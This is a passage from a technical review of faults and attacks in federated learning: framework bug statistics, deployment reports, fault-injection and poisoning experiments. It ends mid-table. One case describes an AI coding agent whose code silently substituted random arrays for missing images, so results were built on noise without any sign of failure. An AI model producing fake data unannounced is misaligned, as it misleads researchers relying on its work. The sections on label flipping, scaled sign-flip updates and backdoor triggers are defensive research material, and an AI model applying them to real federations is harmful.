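By the fourth round the second feature is more important than the first, and by the tenth it accounts for nearly the whole score. The loss is zero throughout, so a test set would not reveal the change. The new attribution agrees little with the original model's explanation, but it is faithful, because the new model depends mostly on the second feature. The old and new models differ only on inputs with unequal features, which never occur in the data but could occur if one sensor broke.

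Honest training does not repair the shift. Because the features are equal, every honest gradient changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. A single bad round would leave the model at (0.8, 0.2) permanently.

The coordinate-wise median stays at (1, 0), since four of the five values for each weight are identical. Krum and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end also give (1, 0). This protection depends on the honest clients agreeing. Suppose noisy labels make the four honest clients change both weights by −0.10, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 in every round, while the fifth still returns (0, 1). After one round the honest values for w₁ are 0.90, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.10, and the fifth client's 0 makes 0.95 the median. For w₂ the median is 0.05. The same shift recurs each round, so after ten rounds the weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the predictions are still unchanged.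 The median limits the error in each round to the spread of the honest updates, but small errors can add up over many rounds in a direction that does not change the loss. Krum would not drift here, because it would return one honest client's weights as a whole.

For some models, a bound on the error in the weights also gives a bound on the error in the explanations. If the loss is strongly convex, there is a single best set of weights, and results like those of Yin and colleagues limit how far the learned weights can be from it. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, an error of at most ε in a weight changes its feature's attribution by at most ε|xᵢ|. The two-feature loss is not strongly convex because it is flat along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. The losses of neural networks usually have many such flat directions, so testing whether a robust rule protects their explanations requires experiments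 that attack the explanations directly.

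## Observation: faults recorded in federated learning software and in running federations

Unlike the theorems, bug reports and accounts of running federations show which faults actually happen. They cover only the faults that somebody noticed, and they rarely include measurements of the damage to the global model's accuracy. None of those described here includes measurements of the effect on explanations.

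### How 1,119 bugs were collected and classified

A federated learning framework is a software library that handles communication, local training and aggregation. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bugs in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2023) examined 17 of them, including FATE, PySyft, Flower and TensorFlow Federated. They began with 45 frameworks on GitHub and dropped those that were inactive or had no suitable bug records or source code.

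From the remaining 17 they took all 676 closed issues (problem reports) and 514 merged pull requests (accepted code changes) tagged "bug" before 22 February 2023. They removed 396 issues that no merged pull request linked to, and added 32 issues and 136 pull requests that concerned bugs but lacked the tag. That left 312 issues and 650 pull requests. Many pull requests fixed several unrelated bugs at once, and the final bug count was 1,119.

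Two of the researchers classified every bug by hand. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 53% at first and rose above 92% after they revised the categories. The final classification has 12 symptoms, 12 root causes and 18 fix patterns.

Logic errors, meaning wrong, missing or redundant steps in the code, were the most common root cause (37.4% of bugs). Assignment problems, where a variable gets the wrong value or none, caused 28.4%. Wrong or missing conditions caused 11.1%, and wrong or missing calls to library functions caused 8.7%. The other causes were typos (5.5%), documentation errors (4.6%), type errors (2.8%), faulty exception handling (2.2%), incompatible dependencies (1.7%), computation errors (1.1%), concurrency errors (0.4%) and a wrong module structure (0.2%). A plus sign in place of a minus in a training step would probably count as a computation error, of which there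 were only 12.

Developers fixed 81.4% of the bugs by changing source code and 11.0% by changing configuration files, where they nearly always corrected the value of a setting. The remaining fixes changed documentation, scripts, comments or the module structure.

FATE accounts for 733 of the bugs, or 66%, while the widely used Flower accounts for 16. This gap probably reflects how carefully each project tags its bugs as much as the quality of its code. Because most of the bugs come from FATE, the percentages mainly describe that project.

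### Bugs that stop a run and bugs that let it finish

A bug that lets training finish with a wrong result can affect the global model unnoticed, unlike a bug that stops training. Shao and colleagues did not sort bugs this way, so the last column of the table is inferred from their definitions.

| Symptom | Share of bugs | Likely effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Functional error (a result differs from the expected one) | 48.6% | continues, possibly with a wrong result |
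| Crash | 30.5% | stops |
| Unknown | 8.8% | unclear |
| Build error | 3.2% | never starts |
| Performance degradation | 2.4% | continues, but slowly or with poor accuracy |
| Hang | 1.6% | never ends |
| Installation failure | 1.5% | never starts |
| Security vulnerability | 1.0% | continues |
| Privacy leak | 0.6% | continues |
| Warning | 0.6% | continues |
| Flaky test (results vary although nothing changed) | 0.5% | unclear |
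| Memory leak | 0.4% | continues until memory runs out |

Crashes, hangs, build errors and installation failures account for 412 bugs (37%). Functional errors and performance degradation account for 571 (51%). The study counted functional errors that eventually caused a crash as crashes, so the 51% excludes them.

But far fewer than 51% of the bugs would have corrupted a global model. About two thirds of all bugs involved auxiliary parts of the frameworks, such as command parsers, example programs and tests. The parts that most directly turn data into a model had at most 242 bugs, or 22% of the total: 117 in the learning algorithms, 67 in data preprocessing, 39 in model training and 19 in aggregation. If functional errors were as common among these as among all bugs, they would number about 118, or 11% of the total. This is a rough guess, because a bug elsewhere can also change what a client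 trains on. For example, FATE's documentation did not mention that users must restart a service after changing a model's parameters, so they might have trained with the old ones.

Wrong results are harder to notice when the code that measures accuracy is wrong. *Understanding Developer Pain Points in Federated Learning* (Saed, Alam and Roy, 2026) sorted 495 Stack Overflow posts and 9,116 GitHub issues and pull requests from 92 projects by topic. Developers' persistent difficulties included the correctness of evaluation and metrics, and unstable training on non-IID data. Many of these entries are questions or feature requests, so they can't be used to calculate a fault rate.

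Framework bugs also differ from the faults in the theory section, where the bad clients are a minority. If all clients run the same version, they may all have the same bug. Taking the median of their updates then gives no protection, and no client stands out.

### A silent fault in 1,700 training jobs

*Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management* (Thareja, Safri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. An AI coding agent had written the software for a federated experiment on lung scans and chest X-rays, which ran on a testbed with five or ten simulated clients. The training script looked for each client's images in a directory with a different name from the one where an earlier step had saved them. When it found no images, it substituted arrays of random numbers. All 1,700 training jobs in the three reported configurations therefore trained on noise, and all of them exited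 normally.

The server tested the resulting models on real images, and they were about as accurate as a model that always guesses the more common class. The researchers considered this low but unremarkable for federated learning on varied medical images, and they discovered the fault only after reporting the results. After a one-line fix, accuracy was between 93.6% and 95.3% on the lung scans and between 66.1% and 67.6% on the X-rays.

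The experiment included ordinary centralised training for comparison, which read the real images and scored higher. Even this gap did not lead anyone to suspect a fault, because people expect federated training to lose some accuracy. A real federation usually has no centralised model to compare against.

The fault was exposed when ten sessions of a language model each checked the code against a written specification that forbade synthetic replacement data. All ten flagged a violation of that rule, and four traced it to the directory name. Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that the rule more or less specified what to look for.

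They recorded nine defects during development. Six made a job fail, and three left no trace at runtime. Of the other two silent defects, one kept a parameter of the algorithm from reaching the training code, and the other made experiments running at the same time share an output path. Nine defects in one code base are too few to estimate a general rate, but they confirm that silent faults occur in practice and can remain when developers debug only in response to failures.

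### Dropout in Google's phone federation

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed operating figures for cross-device federations. It describes Google's production system for Android phones, which had about 10 million phones active daily and trained models including the next-word model of the Gboard keyboard. A phone took part only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network. On average, between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out because of computation errors, network failures or a change in these conditions. To compensate, the server typically invited 130% of the phones it needed.

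The paper also classifies about 1.47 million training sessions from one population of phones. In 75%, the phone trained and delivered its update. In 22%, it finished training but the server rejected the update because it arrived too late, and in 2% something interrupted the phone. The late updates are mostly due to the server inviting more phones than it needs. If it invites 130 and stops at 100, it discards 23% of them even when nothing goes wrong.

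The paper does not divide the 6% to 10% by cause, so the share due to software faults is unknown. Dropout was higher during the day than at night, which could bias the model. The requirement for an unmetered network adds to the bias, because in some countries most people rarely have access to one. Google compared each finished model with alternatives in live tests on users, which should reveal an inferior model. It had not found this bias to be a problem in practice.

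Google's engineers could not inspect the phones directly, so they logged each step of a training session and counted how often each sequence of steps occurred. A failed upload after training suggested a network problem, while an error right after training started suggested a problem with the model. The engineers learned from these logs that some phones were training when they shouldn't have been, and that dropout was much higher than expected. But a phone that trains normally on wrong labels produces the same sequence as one that trains on correct labels, so the logs measure interruptions and give almost no information about bad data.

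Old software also caused trouble, because phones could be running a version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow many months older than the one an engineer had used. About once every three months, the team met an incompatible change that it could fix by rewriting the model's computation. Changes that needed a complex workaround were slightly less frequent. To catch such problems before release, the team tested every training task on each TensorFlow version it was meant to support.

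### Annotation errors in the FeTS brain-tumour federation

Bad data turned up in FeTS, a federation of hospitals and research centres that trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a brain tumour, on MRI scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports 71 sites and 6,314 patients. Only 49 of the sites trained as separate live clients. Six others held back their data for testing, and a single extra node supplied the data of the other 16, which were already public.

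Experts at each site had to mark three regions of every tumour by a common protocol. During training, the organisers found and corrected some wrong annotations by monitoring the global model's score on validation cases at the sites. They could find only errors large enough to change the overall score this way. They found subtler errors after training by looking for sites where the model scored unusually low.

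One of these was Site 48, which had 46 cases. The model's scores there were significantly below the federation's average for all three tumour regions and hardly improved, while the average kept rising. Pati and colleagues conclude that federated learning is robust to such errors. The evidence for this is weak, because Site 48 held only about 0.8% of the training sites' cases. If the server weighted updates by the amount of data, it diluted the site's errors more than a hundredfold. The researchers also say they do not know how much better the model would have been without the bad data. Finding out would have required retraining it with the labels corrected or the site left out.

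The low scores at Site 48 also do not prove that the model worked badly on its patients, because the site's validation cases probably had wrong annotations too, and a correct outline would have scored low against them. Smaller errors are even harder to identify, since experts disagree about where a tumour ends. The paper cites variability of 20% when the same expert marks a tumour again and 28% between experts.

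The paper gives no count of sites or cases with wrong annotations. The organisers gave every site the same software to convert, align and clean its scans, and checked for corrupted files. In a survey afterwards, 96% of the training sites called the documentation on preparing data essential and thought that without it the annotations could have been inconsistent. These are opinions about what might have gone wrong, and the actual rate of preprocessing errors remains unknown. The paper does mention training time lost to problems that were harming the global model before anyone had identified them.

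### Few live federations to observe

FeTS is exceptionally large. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) cites a count in which only ten of 107 health-care studies of federated learning reported a real deployment. Even large networks often train on data from only a small share of their member sites. The German network RACOON has software at 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training used 582 lung scans from six sites. Of the 107 studies, 78 used custom-built software and 13 used an open-source framework, so Shao and colleagues' bug statistics may not describe the software that most medical federations run.

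*A Federated Artificial Intelligence Framework for Optimizing Pancreatic Cancer Treatment* (2026) reports that one participating site kept its clinical data in a non-standard format. The project recommends agreeing on a common data model early and standardising how sites generate and clean their data, as well as the final format. The paper does not report an error rate or any effect on the model.

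### No documented attack in these reports

None of these deployment reports documents a malicious client in a production federation, but that is weak evidence that attacks don't happen. Google's paper describes a system design, not a record of security incidents, and the system's optional secure aggregation hides individual updates, including harmful ones. Even when an operator finds a bad update, the update alone doesn't show whether the cause was accidental. Pati and colleagues treat Site 48 as a data quality problem, which is the natural reading, but their evidence of wrong annotations and low scores does not rule out deliberate tampering.

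The operators prepared for attacks. Google used an Android feature to check that only genuine phones and apps took part, which gives some protection against poisoned data from hacked devices. Bonawitz and colleagues did not address content farms, which could steer a model by feeding false activity into large numbers of genuine phones. FeTS relied on trust between institutions that knew each other, as well as on encrypted connections and protected hardware. Pati and colleagues list poisoned updates among the remaining threats.

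*Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) describes a federation of Dutch and British institutions whose software blocks and logs any attempt by a site to send model parameters outside its assigned time window or to take part beyond its approved study. A count of blocked attempts from such a log would be useful evidence, but it would not include poisoned updates sent at the permitted time.

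## Experiments with accidental faults: effects on accuracy

Fault injection measures how much accuracy a model loses because of a fault. Researchers take a working federation, usually a simulated one, and train the model with and without a known fault at some of the clients. Accounts of running federations rarely allow this comparison, because nobody trained the same model without the fault. Fault injection does not show how often faults occur. The experiments described here measured the quality of predictions, and none of them measured explanations.

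### The missing client's share of the data

Huang and colleagues tested dropout on a weed detector for three rural sites. The detector classifies points in near-infrared images as grass or one of three weeds. Site A held 62% of the samples, site B 31% and site C 6%. Sites A and B had all four classes, while site C had only grass and one weed. The best models the sites trained alone reached accuracies of 70%, 60% and 40%. FedAvg reached 93.6% after 2,000 rounds, and a model trained on pooled data reached 98.9%.

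The researchers then made one site at a time skip rounds at random. When site A took part in 75% of the rounds, accuracy barely changed. At 25% participation it fell by less than 15%, and most of that drop came between 50% and 25% participation. Dropout at site B or C reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Site B had almost a third of the data, but its absence did little harm, probably because site A had plenty of examples of the same four classes.

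### Failed uploads and failed downloads

Huang and colleagues also simulated failed uploads and failed downloads separately. Failed uploads reduced accuracy by less than 4%, and failed downloads reduced it more at every site.

They don't explain the difference, but it may follow from the averaging formula. Suppose one weight of the global model has reached 1.0, and a normal round of training raises it by 0.1 at every site. If site A's upload fails, the server averages the other two models and still gets 1.1. If site A's download fails, the site continues from its own last model, where the weight is, say, 0.7, and returns 0.8. The average is then 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 1.1 ≈ 0.91, so the round moves the global model backwards. A site that misses several downloads in a row also drifts towards the much worse model it would have trained alone.

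The same mechanism might explain why complete dropout at site A lowered accuracy by up to 15% but failed uploads lowered it by less than 4%, even though the affected site contributes nothing to that round's average in either case. An absent site also misses downloads, so it may return with an outdated model.

Qu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Federated Learning to Communication Error?*, studied a related fault, random bit errors in the transmitted numbers. Errors in different clients' uploads partly cancel in the average, so their effect shrinks as the number of clients n grows. An error in the download changes the model from which all clients start, and averaging does not remove it. Clients in this set-up also upload only their updates, whose values span a narrower range than the full weights, so a flipped bit changes them less. The bit error rates (BER) that do equal harm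 in the two directions are related by

BER_down = BER_up / (2n) × (range of updates / range of weights)²

With five clients and weights that span ten times the range of the updates, the predicted limit on the error rate is a thousand times lower for downloads than for uploads. In tests on handwritten digits, training withstood errors in one upload bit in 10, but only one download bit in 10,000. When the clients uploaded full weights instead of updates, the limit for uploads fell to one bit in 1,000, also as predicted. Every client received the same corrupted model here, whereas only one site at a time missed its download in the weed experiment. The results therefore support the finding that download faults do more harm than upload faults, but they don't show that the mechanism is the same.

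### Classes that depend on one client

Huang and colleagues recommend FedAvg for federations with unreliable rural infrastructure. Their weed data had only four classes, and two sites had all of them. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, tested federations whose members had less in common. Between four and ten simulated organisations trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, or on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In each run one organisation, usually the one with the most data, took part in only two of the 20 rounds and missed both training and evaluation in the other 18.

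In the basic four-member set-up for CIFAR-10, the failing organisation held about 41% of all the pictures, but 81% of the deer pictures and 82% of the frog pictures. The other members' data could therefore replace its pictures of some classes much better than its pictures of others, such as deer and frogs.

The final model was best when the organisation took part in the last two rounds. When it took part in two rounds in the middle of training, the global model's score rose immediately and then fell back within a few rounds. An early failure repaired before the end may therefore do less harm than a late one. This forgetting happens because a client with hardly any deer trains almost entirely on examples labelled "not a deer", and each example slightly lowers the model's score for deer.

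A longer study by the same researchers, Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2026), in *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality*, added tables and solar-power measurements and extended training to 30 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an organisation that took part in the first two and the last two rounds did more for the model than one present only at the end, but the result still fell short of training without a failure. There were two notable exceptions to the benefit of returning late:

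- In a two-class census dataset with highly skewed data, the late return of the largest client lowered the score. That client had mostly examples of one class, while the other three together had more of the other class, and the model had adapted to them.
- When each organisation alone held one of the classes, timing no longer mattered. The researchers did not isolate the reason, but two rounds may be too few to learn a class that no other client has.

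Losing an honest client does not always make the model worse. In one four-member CIFAR-10 federation in the 2026 study, the global model scored highest without an organisation whose data was very unusual. But that score covered all the clients' data together, so it can hide a loss for the missing organisation. In both studies, the global model usually performed worse on the failed organisation's own data. Adding members with similar data reduced this loss, while adding members with new classes of their own could increase it.

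### Missing clients also distort the evaluation

If a client is missing when the federation tests its model, the test leaves out the cases on which the model is likely to be weakest. Both studies by Stricker and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. Suppose a model has an F1 score of 0.65 on each of nine classes and zero on a tenth that only the failed client holds. The average over all ten classes is 0.585, but without the failed client's test data the federation would report 0.65.

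The amount of missing test data mattered less than its composition. In one CIFAR-100 experiment in the 2025 study, the failure reduced the test set from 4,311 pictures to 1,850, a loss of 57%, but all 100 classes were still represented and the score hardly changed. When the classes were distributed more unevenly, the evaluation again became too optimistic. The 2026 study found the same bias in the tabular and solar-power data. An operator who uses such a score to decide when to stop training or whether to release the model could therefore miss the damage.

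The researchers also tried to predict which organisation's failure would do the most harm by calculating a Shapley value for each one. These values measure a participant's contribution to training, unlike SHAP, which measures how input features contribute to a prediction. In the 2025 study, the failure of the organisation with the highest value did the most immediate harm, but the ranking of the others was less informative. In the 2026 study, organisations with higher values did not reliably cause more damage when they failed. The method also requires a test dataset on the server.

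### Mislabelled data

For accidental mislabelling, Huang and colleagues used photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in Wellington, New Zealand, with 17 categories. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random example of a class a higher score than a random example from outside it. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. After 20 rounds the results were:

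| Clients in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 15 with correct labels | about 0.90 |
| 8 with correct labels and 7 with mislabelled data | 0.86 |
| Only the 8 with correct labels | about 0.88 |

Leaving the seven clients out lowered AUROC by 0.02, and keeping them in with wrong labels lowered it by another 0.02. Including their data was therefore slightly worse than excluding it, but the difference was small for a fault at nearly half the clients. The paper does not give the share of wrong labels at the seven clients or report repeated runs, and differences as small as 0.02 may be partly due to chance. The share of correct predictions may also have fallen further than AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks examples.

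Other experiments found much greater damage. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, simulated 100 clients with 200 images each, and ten clients trained in each round. They compared random mislabelling with a consistent shift, in which all images of class 1 were labelled 2, all images of class 2 were labelled 3, and so on. The consistent shift did more harm, and learning failed when it affected seven of the ten classes.

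If 60% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong at random, 40% of the deer pictures still have the label "deer", while each wrong label appears on fewer than 7% of them. The correct label is still by far the most common, so a model can still learn it. A consistent shift instead gives every picture in a class the same wrong label. If all clients shift seven of the ten classes, a model that learns its training labels perfectly will score only about 30% on correctly labelled test images.

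*FedDebug* (2023), a paper on finding faulty clients, shows that the damage from one client can also rise steeply with the severity of its fault. The paper measures severity by a noise rate between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0.6, the faulty client lowered the global model's accuracy only from 73.8% to 71.1%. At a rate close to 1, accuracy fell to 57%.

Tsai and colleagues also tested whether a server should exclude bad clients. When 80% of the clients had the consistent shift, training only on the other 20% gave better results. When the unusual clients had correct labels but only a few of the classes, excluding them reduced accuracy. Their measure of data quality, the accuracy of each client's model on a test set held by the server, falls in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

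### The size of the update

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, setting one client's learning rate too high did more damage than mislabelled data at seven clients. They trained the wildlife classifier with six clients, all with correct labels, and raised the learning rate of one of them from the usual 0.0001. The final AUROC stayed at about 0.88 for rates up to 0.004, but never exceeded 0.5 at higher rates, where the global model was no better than guessing.

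The size of the faulty client's update explains much of this. The clients trained with Adam, which divides each gradient by its own recent size, so a single step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, however large the gradient. After s steps, a client with learning rate η has moved each weight by at most about ηs. If all six clients have equal shares and take the same number of steps, the misconfigured client can move the average by up to about ηs/6. The other five, with a learning rate of 0.0001, can together move it by up to about 5 × 0.0001 × s/6. The two limits are equal when η = 0.0005. At η = 0.004, the misconfigured client can move the model about eight times as far as the other five combined.

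Yet the model was still sound at 0.004, so the client's dominance did no harm by itself. Its labels were correct, and its large updates presumably still improved the model. Above 0.004, the client's own training probably began to fail. A small increase in the learning rate can turn useful training into harmful training, as the simplest case shows. In ordinary gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss ½cw² with learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the distance shrinks if η is below 2/c and grows if it is above. Over 40 steps, a learning rate 5% below that limit (a factor of −0.9) reduces the distance to about 1.5% of its original value, while a rate 5% above it (a factor of −1.1) increases the distance 45-fold.

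Adam limits the length of each step, so the weights would not grow this fast, but they could jump back and forth across the minimum without settling. The other five clients could then undo only a small part of the damage before the next harmful update arrived. A network also scores an AUROC of 0.5 if it gives the same output for every image, and large steps can cause this by pushing its internal units to a point where they no longer respond to any input. Huang and colleagues did not examine the weights, so this part of the explanation is untested.

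Wrong labels also do more harm when a client's updates are larger. In another test, Huang and colleagues gave one of the six clients mislabelled data and raised its learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001. The final AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, and training took longer to converge. A client with correct labels had done no harm at 0.001 or 0.004. At 0.001, the mislabelled client could move the average twice as far as the other five combined, and in a partly wrong direction. The researchers suggest that their low learning rate is one reason mislabelling at seven of 15 clients did so little damage.

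### Accidents and attacks on the same systems

Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, compared accidental faults with attacks on the same models and datasets. They ran 496 configurations ten times each and reported the median accuracy. For the faults they used mutation operators, small artificial defects that software testers insert into a program to see whether their tests catch them. The study applied four such operators to the clients' data:

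- Delete removed 75% of a client's examples.
- Unbalance removed 75% of the examples in the classes that were already rarer than average.
- Overlap copied 75% of the examples of one of the client's two largest classes and gave the copies the label of the other.
- Noise added random variation to the pixels.

Three of the attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy. Label flip replaced labels with random ones, random update sent random numbers instead of a trained update, and sign flip reversed the update and multiplied it by ten. The researchers judged the fourth, a backdoor attack, by how often its hidden trigger worked, so its results are not comparable with those of the other three.

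The first experiments had 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, under FedAvg when half the clients were faulty or malicious. Each value is an average over three degrees of non-IID data. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalance (fault) | −0.6 | −0.2 |
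| Overlap (fault) | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Delete (fault) | −4.3 | −0.1 |
| Noise (fault) | −5.7 | −2.8 |
| Label flip (attack) | −39.0 | −21.3 |
| Random update (attack) | −66.1 | −77.8 |
| Sign flip, × 10 (attack) | −66.1 | −77.8 |

The attacks did far more damage than the faults. Random update and sign flip reduced both models to guessing, and on CIFAR-10 they did so with only 10% of the clients malicious. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of intent, because all four faults changed only the data, while the two strongest attacks changed the update and made it very large. Eslami Abyane and colleagues left out faults in the training process because all clients run the same code, so such a fault would probably affect all of them at once. However, a setting can be wrong at only one client, as it was at the misconfigured wildlife client.

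The sign-flip attack gets much of its effect from multiplying the update by ten. Suppose ten clients have equal weight, and the correct update for each is u. If one of them sends −10u, the average is (9u − 10u)/10 = −0.1u, and the model moves slightly in the wrong direction. If a programmer's sign error made that client send −u instead, the average would be 0.8u, and training would only slow down. If five of the ten clients had the sign error, the average would be zero and the model would stop learning.

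The label-flip result is harder to classify as an attack. The researchers drew on a set of mutation operators that also includes changing training labels, and they left that operator out only because it duplicated the label-flip attack. They also note that human mislabelling could cause the same problems. If counted as an accident, random labels at half the clients would be by far the worst fault in the table, with a loss of 39 points on CIFAR-10. The type and size of the change therefore explain more of the difference than intent does.

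### An accident worse than an attack

In a second set of experiments, Eslami Abyane and colleagues trained models to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using 1,723 brain scans from six real medical centres. FedAvg reached 75% accuracy without faults. Overlap, which was nearly harmless on the ten-class pictures, reduced accuracy to 46% when it affected half the centres. A model that called everyone healthy would have scored about 65%. Label flipping, a deliberate attack, did less damage here than this accidental fault, leaving accuracy at 54% when it affected half the centres.

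The researchers say this is because the scans have only two classes, so the fault affects both, while in the ten-class data it leaves eight classes untouched at each client. The copies also change the balance of the labels. Suppose a centre with the federation's overall mix, 34.5% Alzheimer's scans, copies 75% of its healthy scans and labels the copies as Alzheimer's. Then 56% of its examples would have the Alzheimer's label. Its dataset would also grow by almost half, so a server that weights clients by their amount of data would give the faulty centre more influence.

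The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean withstood this fault well, and with a smaller proportion of faulty centres they performed as if there were no fault. They had no clear advantage over FedAvg against label flipping, and they did worse than FedAvg when half the centres had flipped labels. A rule may therefore protect against one kind of wrong label but not another.

### The number of clients

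In a larger federation, each client usually has a smaller share of the average, and another client is more likely to have similar data. Stricker and colleagues saw the effect of similar data on CIFAR-10 in 2025. As the federation grew from four to ten members, the global model became more useful to the organisation that had dropped out if the new members' data resembled its own.

Adding clients also helps when every client is faulty, as long as the faults are independent. Qu and colleagues corrupted 10% of the bits in every client's upload and found that training improved steadily as they increased the number of clients from one to eight. If 100 clients with equal shares each make an independent random error of typical size 1 in a weight, the average is typically off by 0.1. If all 100 make the same error of size 1, for example because of a bug in shared software, the average is off by 1.

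In a small federation, the proportion of faulty clients can be a poor measure of how much data is affected. The six medical centres each held between 4.3% and 35.9% of the scans. Three faulty centres are half the clients, but they could hold from 32% to 68% of the scans, depending on which three are faulty.

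## Experiments with deliberate poisoning: effects on accuracy

The damage from a deliberate attack depends heavily on the share of clients the attacker controls. Many tests of attacks on robust aggregation assume that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. Critics argue that an attacker who alters updates on phones could realistically control up to 0.01% of clients, and they found much smaller losses in accuracy at that level. The measured damage also depends on the attacker's aim, which clients the server selects in the last rounds, and how the researchers define a successful attack.

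### Three aims and how to measure them

For an untargeted attack, which aims to lower accuracy on all inputs, researchers measure the difference in overall accuracy with and without the attack.

An attack on one class is meant to make the model misclassify examples of that class, such as dogs. Researchers usually measure the attack's effect by the recall of that class, which is the share of its test examples that the model labels correctly.

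A backdoor attack plants a hidden trigger that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Researchers need to measure both the attack success rate (how often the trigger works) and the accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes artificial triggers, which someone must add to the input, from semantic triggers, which occur naturally, such as stripes in the background of a photograph of a car.

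Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether an attack has achieved either of the last two aims. On a test set of ten equally large classes, an attack that cuts the recall of one class from 80% to 40% lowers overall accuracy by only 4 points, and a perfect backdoor does not lower it at all.

A score from a single round can also be misleading. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging the success rate over the last 10% of rounds and reporting its spread. If a trigger works 95% of the time in half of those rounds and 15% in the other half, the mean is 55% with a standard deviation of 40 points, but the final round alone might give 95%.

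### Label flipping against one class

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) tested an attacker who can change only the labels on the devices it controls and knows nothing about the model. Fifty clients held random samples of CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, so their data did not differ systematically. In each of 200 rounds, the server drew five clients and took a plain average of their updates. Every malicious client relabelled all its images of one class as another.

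The table shows how many percentage points of recall the attacked class lost, averaged over ten runs.

| Malicious clients | Dog → cat (CIFAR-10) | Shirt → T-shirt (Fashion-MNIST) | Trousers → dress (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −1.0 (a gain) | 0.1 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 40.3 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
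| 50% | 69.2 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

A single malicious client (2%) had almost no effect. With 20 malicious clients (40%), the model no longer recognised any dogs, although 60% of the dog pictures in the federation still had the right label. This may be because malicious clients have no pictures labelled "dog", so their training makes the model forget dogs, just as training by honest clients with hardly any deer made it forget deer in the dropout experiments.

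Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.3% to 74.4% in that case. Dogs are a tenth of the test images, so the drop in dog recall should have lowered overall accuracy by about 6.9 points. Gains in the other classes must have offset about 3 of those points. Most of that gain probably came from cats, since the model now labelled doubtful animals as cats. In a comparison that appears to use 10% malicious clients, dogs lost 6.1 points of recall, cats gained 3.0, and the other eight classes together changed by 0.2. Overall accuracy therefore fell by about 0.3 points, which an operator would hardly notice.

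The attack worked even on classes that the clean model rarely confused. The clean model mistook only 16 test pictures of aeroplanes for birds, compared with 200 pictures of dogs for cats. With 40% malicious clients, recall fell by 73 points for aeroplanes, slightly more than for dogs.

### Early and late attacks

When Tolpegin and colleagues limited malicious clients to the first 75 rounds, the model recovered soon after the attack stopped and ended with about the same recall as a clean one. A few runs on CIFAR-10 needed 50 to 100 extra rounds to recover. When the attack began at round 75, recall varied widely from round to round, and in one CIFAR-10 example the final model was about 10 points worse than a clean one.

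Recall swung with the random draw of clients. A round with three or four more malicious clients than the one before could lower recall by 40 to 60 points, and a similar drop in their number could restore it. The final model therefore depended especially on the last round. If that round included at least one malicious client, the final recall of the attacked class was 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if all five clients were honest. When 5 of 50 clients are malicious and five are drawn each round, the last round has a 42% chance of including at least one malicious client, so two runs of the same attack can produce very different final models by chance.

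An attacker might get its devices selected more often by keeping them always ready to join when few honest phones are available. In simulations where the server selected malicious clients more often than honest ones, recall fell by more than 20 points when malicious clients made up at least 10% of the population. Below 10%, extra availability made little difference because there were too few malicious clients to fill the places.

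### Poisoned updates against the average and robust rules

An untargeted attacker who can rewrite its updates typically looks for the update that moves the result furthest from the average of the honest clients' updates while the robust rule still accepts it. Attacks on robust rules can work very well when a large share of clients is malicious, as Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack on Krum did with 20% of the clients.

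Shejwalkar and colleagues tested such attacks, including stronger versions that they designed, with far fewer malicious clients. They simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, from which the server drew 25 to 50 per round. The datasets were CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits, divided by writer) and Purchase (shopping records). They tested the average, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, which shortens any update longer than a fixed limit τ to length τ before averaging.

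Norm bounding would have helped in the earlier example of five clients, where four send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 and the fifth sends −10. With a limit of 1.2, the server treats −10 as −1.2, and the average becomes 0.56 instead of −1.2. In general, if the limit is τ, a malicious client with share λ can move the average by at most 2λτ compared with sending its honest update. This is 0.2% of the limit for a client with a 0.1% share and 40% for one with a 20% share.

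The losses in overall accuracy were as follows.

| Malicious clients | Aggregation rule | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
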